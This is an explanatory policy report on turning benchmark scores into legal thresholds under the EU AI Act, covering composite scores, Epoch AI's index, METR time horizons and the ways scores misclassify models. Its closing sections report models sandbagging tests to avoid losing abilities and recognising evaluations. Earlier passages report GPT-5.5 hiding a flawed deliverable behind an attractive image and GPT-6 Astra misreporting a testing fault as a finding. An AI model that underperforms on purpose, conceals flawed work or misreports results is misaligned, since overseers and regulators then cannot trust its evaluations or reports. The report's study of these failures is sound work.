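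### Who can run the model at home

The parameter count is more useful for estimating what hardware a model needs. Multiplying total parameters by the bytes per parameter gives the minimum memory. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes about 15 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming graphics card. Kimi K3 would need dozens of such cards.

This matters for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's parameters in July 2026, it let anyone download, modify and run them (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A developer can withdraw a hosted model or block a user, but it has no control over a copy on somebody else's machine. Most people would have to rent a server to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and the company renting it out could still cut them off.

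Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on one gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. If tests show that an open-weight model is dangerous, a low parameter count makes the problem worse, because more people can run it without being observed. A law that applied only to models above a minimum size would exempt those models.

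## How could benchmark scores be turned into a legal threshold?

Benchmark scores are closer to what the EU's AI Act is about than training compute or parameter counts, because they measure what a model can do rather than how it was built. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Exceeding the Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, so a benchmark test could also bring in a model trained with less compute. But the article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score would qualify.

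The definition is also relative to the most advanced models, so a model's category depends on what other companies have released. To apply it, a regulator has to rank models by general ability and then decide how far down the ranking "most advanced" goes.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with the number for a reference model, an existing model that the regulator has chosen as the dividing line. The paper, another of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, leaves open whether the Commission should use this method to classify systemic-risk models.

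### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are already widely used, with 100 citations as a rough sign. Each should measure a general ability or cover something the others miss. It should be public, so that companies can test their own models, and it must not be saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them, and their cutoff is the top three models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. They suggest that running a benchmark should take no more than about $1,000 in fees and three days of work by one skilled person.

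They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified asks the model to fix problems in real software.
- MLE-bench asks it to build machine-learning systems.

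In SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line. Running both in full would cost too much, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and a "lite" version of MLE-bench.

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, so it doesn't test agents. This is a serious gap for a law concerned with cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer system takes many steps.

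### Combining four scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models. They standardised each benchmark's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so that benchmarks with widely scattered scores wouldn't influence the result more than those on which all the models scored similarly.

They then used principal component analysis, which summarises several related measurements with fewer numbers. Suppose a tailor records the height, arm length and leg length of many customers. Tall people mostly have long arms and legs, so one number for overall size captures most of the differences between them. Principal component analysis calculates this number as the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most between customers. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the resulting number as general capability.

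The two steps reduce to one formula, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, M on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval.

The 5.25 at the end gives the average model in the table a score of zero. The weights look unequal mainly because the formula corrects for the different spreads of the four benchmarks. After standardising, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26%.

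For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calculation is:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

Hobbhahn and colleagues take GPT-4o as the reference model, so a model must score at least as high as GPT-4o to count as having high-impact capabilities. They report GPT-4o's score as 0.99 because they use unrounded weights. The table uses their unrounded results to compare GPT-4o with one model that scores higher and one that scores lower.

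| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Yes, as the reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | No |

Qwen2.5-72B passes because its lead of almost 13 points over GPT-4o on MATH adds 0.29 to its score, which more than offsets the 0.16 it loses on HumanEval. Any weighted sum lets high and low results offset each other, so a model that is outstanding at one thing and mediocre at the rest may stay below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls short mostly because of its GPQA Diamond result, although it is well above the EU's compute threshold.

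Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights can come from the same analysis or from the regulator's own view of what matters. With equal weights, the three models score 64.7%, 63.8% and 59.3%, in the same order as before. A legislature should probably prefer this version because anyone can check an average, while few judges or company lawyers could explain why GPQA Diamond deserves a weight of 3.27.

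### Choosing the reference model

The data come from February 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, for illustration. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic choices.

The choice of reference model affects the outcome far more than the weights do. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities, counting GPT-4o itself, but only two do with o1-preview, an early version of o1. The formula can't determine which reference model is right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the threshold between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that doesn't, but they leave it to the enforcement authority to decide which models those are, on legal, policy and risk grounds.

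### Sparing weaker models the full test

Most models are clearly not among the most advanced, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in steps. A developer first runs MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway. If the model scores below 65%, testing stops. Otherwise the developer runs GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Only models that get past both steps take the remaining tests, including the expensive agent tasks. The percentages are again illustrative.

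On the study's data, the first step would remove 19 of the 33 models (one of them, DeepSeek-R1, only because its test run went wrong). The proposal doesn't make clear whether the second step requires a model to miss both cutoffs or just one, and that ambiguity would invite litigation if it were written into a statute. Three more models drop out if missing one cutoff is enough, but only one does if a model must miss both. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, missed the first cutoff and cleared the second by 0.2 points.

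Developers testing their own models would also need exact instructions. On the four question-answering benchmarks, the model would reason step by step without first seeing worked examples. Developers would run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs on each of the other three. For agent tasks, the regulator would specify the tools or supply ready-made test software.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a review every six months, in which the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, raise the threshold as the best models improve, and update the test instructions. A model once classified as having high-impact capabilities could then lose that classification even if it hasn't changed.

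### How stable is the ranking?

The combined score captures 69% of the variation in the 33 models' standardised scores, so it leaves out almost a third of what distinguishes the models on these tests. The next two components, which pick up differences such as being better at coding than at science, capture 18% and 6%. In the earlier research that Hobbhahn and colleagues build on, three components captured 97% of the variation, compared with about 93% here. Failed test runs may explain part of the difference.

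They also used Kendall's tau to check whether the ranking stays similar when the data change. This measure compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on every score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
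| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

These values are high. A tau of 0.97 means that only about nine of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models changed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the tests preliminary.

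But a legal threshold depends on the order of models near the line, and most of the 528 pairs of models are easy to rank. Noise is very unlikely to put Llama 2 above o3-mini, for example. By the formula, noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically moves a model's combined score by about 0.13. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and missed the line by 0.05, while Qwen2.5-72B cleared it by 0.11. A slightly different test could have put either model on the other side. The method therefore sorts most models reliably, but not those near the line, whose classification companies would be most likely to challenge in court.

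### A scale that outlasts its benchmarks

When a regulator replaces a saturated benchmark, the weights change and a score of 0.99 no longer means what it did, so the regulator has to retest the reference model and every model close to it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is designed to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on a single scale.

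The index borrows from item response theory, which schools use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

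Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the recorded scores. It gives a 90% interval for each model. The calculation uses no information about compute, company or release date. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In the data Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

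The index also includes the models around the Joint Research Centre study's example line. Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.1, Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large scores 128.8, and the versions of GPT-4o score between 128.8 and 129.4. Their intervals are six to eight points wide, so the line at GPT-4o divides models whose index scores are too close to distinguish. Four benchmarks probably exaggerate the differences between these models.

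A law could account for the uncertainty by covering any model whose interval reaches the threshold, at least if the threshold is only an initial filter. The index has other drawbacks for legal use. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value can shift when new results for other models are added, so a company's model could cross a fixed threshold without being retested. A highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI includes a model only once it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which a newly trained model may not have.

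### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Most legislators would not know what an index value of 150 means. The research group METR uses a more familiar unit, the time that a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group calculates it.

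METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of the people who succeeded. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one in Epoch AI's index, but METR measures difficulty by human working time rather than other models' scores.

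*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, and about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

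A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers were also new to each task, so someone who knows the project might need much less time than they did.

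Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

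The horizons also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a measured eight-hour horizon could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

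That would be a serious problem for a law that set its threshold at eight hours. It would matter less if the law used a reference model, because an error in the human times moves the reference model's horizon in the same direction as other models' horizons. ErnestScribbler found something similar for the trend, with the horizon's doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

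METR takes at least one to two weeks to complete an evaluation, and it doesn't evaluate every notable model. That would be slow as a first filter for dozens of models, but it may be reasonable for the few that a quicker filter selects.

METR updated its time horizon measure on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A time horizon based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore overstate how well a model handles work that needs judgment.

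### Distance from the state of the art

A law can also set its threshold by how far a model trails the best one. When OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, they defined "frontier" models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that covers very few models, and a company whose new model was slightly worse than a rival's would escape the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower bar, under which a general-purpose model or system is at the frontier if it trails the best by a year or less.

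Neither definition specifies how to measure performance, but the one-year rule is easy to combine with an index. A model qualifies if it scores at least as high as the best model of a year earlier. On September 1, 2026, the threshold on Epoch AI's index was 150, the score of GPT-5. By early December, it was 153.1, the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The table applies both thresholds to scores from Epoch AI's September data.

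| Model | Index value (90% interval) | Within a year of the best, September 2026? | December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7 to 159.7) | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2 to 154.0) | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 (125.0 to 131.2) | No | No |

The newest models are the hardest to measure, as METR's 66-hour upper bound shows. The one-year delay helps because the rule then requires a precise score only for last year's best model, which the regulator has had a year to test. Developers can also see, several months ahead, roughly where the threshold will be.

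It doesn't keep the group small, though. About 40 of the listed models reach GPT-5's level, and 30 of those also reach Gemini 3 Pro's, not counting any released since September. That is more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a compute threshold should pick out. Several companies now release models close to the best, often in two or three sizes.

A shorter delay would reduce the number of models the law covers and change which countries they come from. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. A one-year rule would usually include the best Chinese models, but a six-month rule would often leave them out.

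Under any relative threshold, models also drop out of the category as the leading models improve. That may make sense for dangers that depend on the balance between attackers and defenders, since defenders can use the newer models too. It makes less sense for help with a biological weapon, which is just as harmful when it comes from last year's model. GLM-5.2 would have left the category less than six months after its release in June 2026, and because it is open-weight, people can keep running their copies indefinitely.

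## How can benchmark scores put a model in the wrong category?

A benchmark threshold only works if a model's score reflects its ability. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tried out their combined score, a fault in the test put DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known models of the time, near the bottom of the ranking. R1, a reasoning model, kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, did not have this problem.

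| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 49.9% | about 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.1% | 7.1% | 25% |
| MATH level 5 | 66.2% | 26.5% | near 0% |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 22.6% | near 0% |
| Combined score | 1.83 | −2.66 | |
| Place among 33 models | 5th | 31st | |

If the threshold had been GPT-4o's score of 0.99, a regulator would have concluded that V3 had high-impact capabilities and that R1 was weaker than Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. R1's score on GPQA Diamond should have raised suspicion, because it is far below random guessing. But under the stepwise version of the proposal, testing would have ended after R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the regulator would never have seen the GPQA Diamond score. The MMLU-Pro score looks like a genuine result from a mediocre model.

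Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose the fault, say that a real system would have to be far more rigorous, and warn that the table may contain other cases like it. It probably does. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, well below what guessing would give. Llama 2 7B got 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, which isn't believable. (That may be one of the few entries that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated because they had no data.)

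The robustness checks don't cover this kind of error, because they added random noise, which raises scores as often as it lowers them. A fault in the test software mostly lowers scores, and here it took tens of points off the reasoning models, then the newest type. Elicitation errors therefore make a benchmark test underinclusive, which is worse for an initial filter than being overinclusive.

### Settings that change the ranking

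Results from 2026 suggest that a standard test setup often lowers some models' scores more than others'. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the setup doesn't have to bring out each model's best performance, because a regulator needs only to compare models. This is true if the setup lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the ARC Prize foundation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official test software, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The software discarded the OpenAI model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI reran the test with one setting that keeps the reasoning between moves and another that summarises old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%. A law that covered every model scoring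 at least as high as Opus 5 would therefore have covered GPT-5.6 Sol when it was tested with those two settings, but not when it was tested with the official software.

The gap persisted in later models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's software the same model scored 99.9%, as Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported. The November figures in thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, include a smaller sibling model too:

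| Model | ARC Prize's standard software | Software adapted to the developer's API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |

A line at 60% would separate the two models in the first column and cover both in the second.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has suggested a sensible rule that excludes software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. He accepts that different companies' models will then run under different conditions. A regulator could adopt the same rule and count the highest score that permitted settings produce, because somebody who wants to misuse a model can use those settings too.

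The rules also need to specify the reasoning effort used in testing, because users can choose how long many models work on a question. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum effort setting on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, but only ties with its rivals one setting lower.

Having an AI run the tests wouldn't necessarily prevent these mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, the same mistake that lowered DeepSeek-R1's score. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

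### How long a fixed line lasts

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which Latent Space described as complete saturation. A law that set its threshold at 50% in July 2025 would have covered no models at first. Fourteen months later, lawmakers would have had almost no room to raise the threshold above GPT-6 Astra's score.

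Other benchmarks stay useful for longer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from over 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports a best score of 8.3% when the exam came out in January 2025 and 48.4% in February 2026. By September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed 57.2% and 65.0% for the two models, both using tools.

Epoch AI's curve for how scores rise with capability gives a rough estimate of how long a benchmark stays useful. If the best models keep gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would need about 18 months to go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI and almost four years on WeirdML. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it good at separating similar models but also shortens its useful life, so a regulator can't really get both fine distinctions and a long useful life from a single benchmark.

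The six benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre proposal have aged quickly:

| Benchmark | What has happened to it |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index in early 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis dropped it as saturated in September 2026 |
| MATH level 5 | o3-mini already scored 95.2% in February 2025 |
| HumanEval | o3-mini scored 97.0%, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected saturation by May 2025 |
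| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value |
| MLE-bench | May still separate the best models |

VentureBeat reported the removal of MMLU-Pro, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the removal of GPQA Diamond. Raschka lists the nine tests in version 5 of the index, which include none of the six. MLE-bench, the one that may remain, belongs to the last and most expensive step of the proposal.

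The proposal's one-point rule for retiring saturated benchmarks would have missed much of this. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath is more than a point below the maximum, yet Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Wrong answer keys are part of the problem, because even a perfect model would lose marks on those questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for this, but someone would first have to find out how many keys are wrong.

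A saturated benchmark can still identify weak models. MMLU-Pro can no longer rank the best models, but a model that scores 40% on it in a sound test is still clearly weak. An old benchmark can therefore still be used to decide which models don't need the full test. It doesn't work for a threshold that has to rise with "the most advanced" models, as the AI Act's definition requires.

Replacing old tests creates a different difficulty. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed Artificial Analysis through three versions of its index in about a week in September 2026:

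| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

A legal threshold of 54 would have covered both models on Monday and neither by the following Monday, even though the models hadn't changed. Retesting a reference model each time wouldn't have been enough if that model were Fable 5.1, because GPT-6 Astra scored below it in two versions and level with it in the third.

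### Questions the model has already seen

A model's training text may include benchmark questions and their answers. The model can then repeat an answer that it couldn't have worked out.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by comparing models' scores on GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics questions, with their scores on over 1,000 new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and in several model families nearly every size showed a drop. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

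An eight-point gain is small compared with what DeepSeek-R1 lost to a token limit, but it's enough to put a model near the line in the wrong category. On MATH level 5, it would add 0.18 to a model's combined score, and Mistral Large missed the line by only 0.05. The results also suggest that contamination mostly inflates the scores of weaker models, so it would tend to make a benchmark test overinclusive.

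OpenAI found errors in SWE-bench Verified that can push scores in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The two effects may not cancel out, because contamination varies from model to model.

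### Choosing which result to report

A developer can also run a test many times, or test many versions of a model, and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4.

Published comparisons often use different conditions for each model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks. The score for Fable 5.2 covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model. The two models also ran at different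 effort settings. A regulator couldn't conclude from two such scores that one model is more capable, although the differences were disclosed and the comparison may well be fair. Journal du Net found few tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run under identical conditions.

Under a legal threshold, companies would have a reason to report their lowest scores instead of their highest. Suppose 2.5 points of noise on each benchmark typically made a model's combined score vary by about 0.13 between runs. The lowest of ten runs would on average be 0.20 below the model's true score. Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.11 above the threshold, would then usually fall below it. The proposal fixes the number of runs for its question-answering benchmarks, but that helps only if the company can't do extra runs privately and choose which ones to submit.

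### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Even a new, clean and correctly run benchmark may not measure the ability in its title, which researchers call a validity problem. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without those, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

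Epoch AI has started grading individual benchmarks. In its October 2026 batch of eight, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight is a small sample, and Epoch AI may have picked doubtful benchmarks to review. Still, a legislature should have a benchmark checked this way before writing it into law.

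Benchmark scores can also be wrong because the work was misjudged, especially when the tasks are open-ended. The Remote Labor Index measures how many of 240 real freelance projects an AI can complete as well as a paid professional. Human evaluators judge the results, but the team also tried using an AI judge. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a flawed 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator, and catching that takes a person who can inspect the file in the right software.

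The human evaluators scored the two models at 6.3% and 8.3%, so the AI judge would have scored them at nearly 19% and about 21%. With a legal threshold of 15%, the judge's scores would have wrongly placed both models in the regulated category. The judge ranked the two models correctly, so a rule based on a reference model would have worked better. But the judge inflated one score more than the other, which could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

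An index can also miss differences that matter at work. Epoch AI's index rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 about equal. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

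The tasks are few (the October round had 11) and come from a single research organisation, so another employer might find a different gap. The result does show that models with the same index value can differ a lot in useful ability. Both models are far above any line that a regulator is likely to draw, so the result doesn't show that the index would misclassify them, but models near the line may differ in the same way. Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest that such differences arise because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. In their trial, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on ones that need judgment.

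### Best performance and reliable performance

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, but give little information about whether it does so every time. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. An example in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

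A law should choose among these numbers according to the risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try ten times and keep the one attempt that works, so a model's best performance is the right guide. When thousands of companies use a model to screen job applicants, the harm comes from its mistakes, so a model that usually does well but gets one application in ten wrong is more dangerous than its top score suggests. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by what the most advanced models can do, so ordinary benchmarks suit that definition fairly well, but they would be a poor guide to the harms from wide use.

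How a benchmark's questions are chosen also matters when picking a reference model. Humanity's Last Exam excluded every question that the models of the time could answer. Live Science reports that about 70,000 attempts yielded roughly 13,000 questions the models could not answer, from which reviewers chose the final set. Any model used in that filter scores unfairly low, because the designers removed the questions it could answer. If a regulator made it the reference model, the threshold would be too low and newer models would pass it too easily.

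### When a low score pays

Companies have so far run benchmarks to impress customers and investors, so nearly all known abuses raise scores. A legal threshold gives a company near it a reason to want a lower score. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and either the developer or the model itself can be responsible.

Developers can get a model into a lower risk category by making it underperform on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that leading models of the time could be made to score poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring about the same on general benchmarks. A good general score therefore doesn't prove that a company ran its other tests honestly.

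Models have also underperformed without being told to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with information suggesting that a high score would lead to some of their abilities being removed. Several scored lower than they did without that information. The setting was artificial, and the results don't show how often models would do this in an ordinary evaluation. But a law that restricts models that score high creates a roughly similar situation in reality, and models may learn about it from their training data.

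Models can increasingly tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily mean underperforming on it, since students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. But a regulator can no longer simply assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

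No law yet uses benchmark scores to decide which models it applies to, so it is unsurprising that no published case shows a company lowering its scores to avoid a legal duty.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and they suggest several ways to catch cheating.

One safeguard is to keep some questions secret. If a model does much better or much worse on the public questions than on hidden ones of the same difficulty, the developer has probably trained on the public ones. Commercial testers already commonly keep questions secret. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a private set of questions for detecting models that have learned the public set too well. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private tests in its index from 20% to 45% over three versions,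 according to TRT Haber.

Hidden questions work best against contamination, but the sets need to be large. GPQA Diamond has about 200 questions. If a regulator wrote 200 hidden ones to match, the scores of a model that gets half of them right could differ by 10 points between the two sets through luck alone. That is enough to account for the largest drop that Zhang and colleagues found. With 1,000 questions in each set, luck would explain a gap of only about 4 points. Hidden questions also don't help if a model does badly on both sets, whether because its developer weakened it overall or because it recognises the style of the test. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

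The regulator could also rerun the tests. Under the proposal, its result replaces the company's if it gets a substantially better score "with the same methods" the company claims to have used. That would catch a company that lied about its results. But it wouldn't have corrected DeepSeek-R1's score, because the same method would have hit the same token limit. It would also have confirmed GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The regulator should be free to try any setting ordinary customers can use. It should also have to investigate warning signs such as a score below random guessing, many missing answers, or a new model that does far worse than the one its developer built it from, any of which would have flagged R1.

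Rerunning an agent test is expensive, unlike rerunning a simple question set. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on its standard run of GPT-6 Astra, while the proposal's guideline for a single benchmark is $1,000. A regulator could afford such a run for a few models near a category boundary, but probably not for every model on the market.

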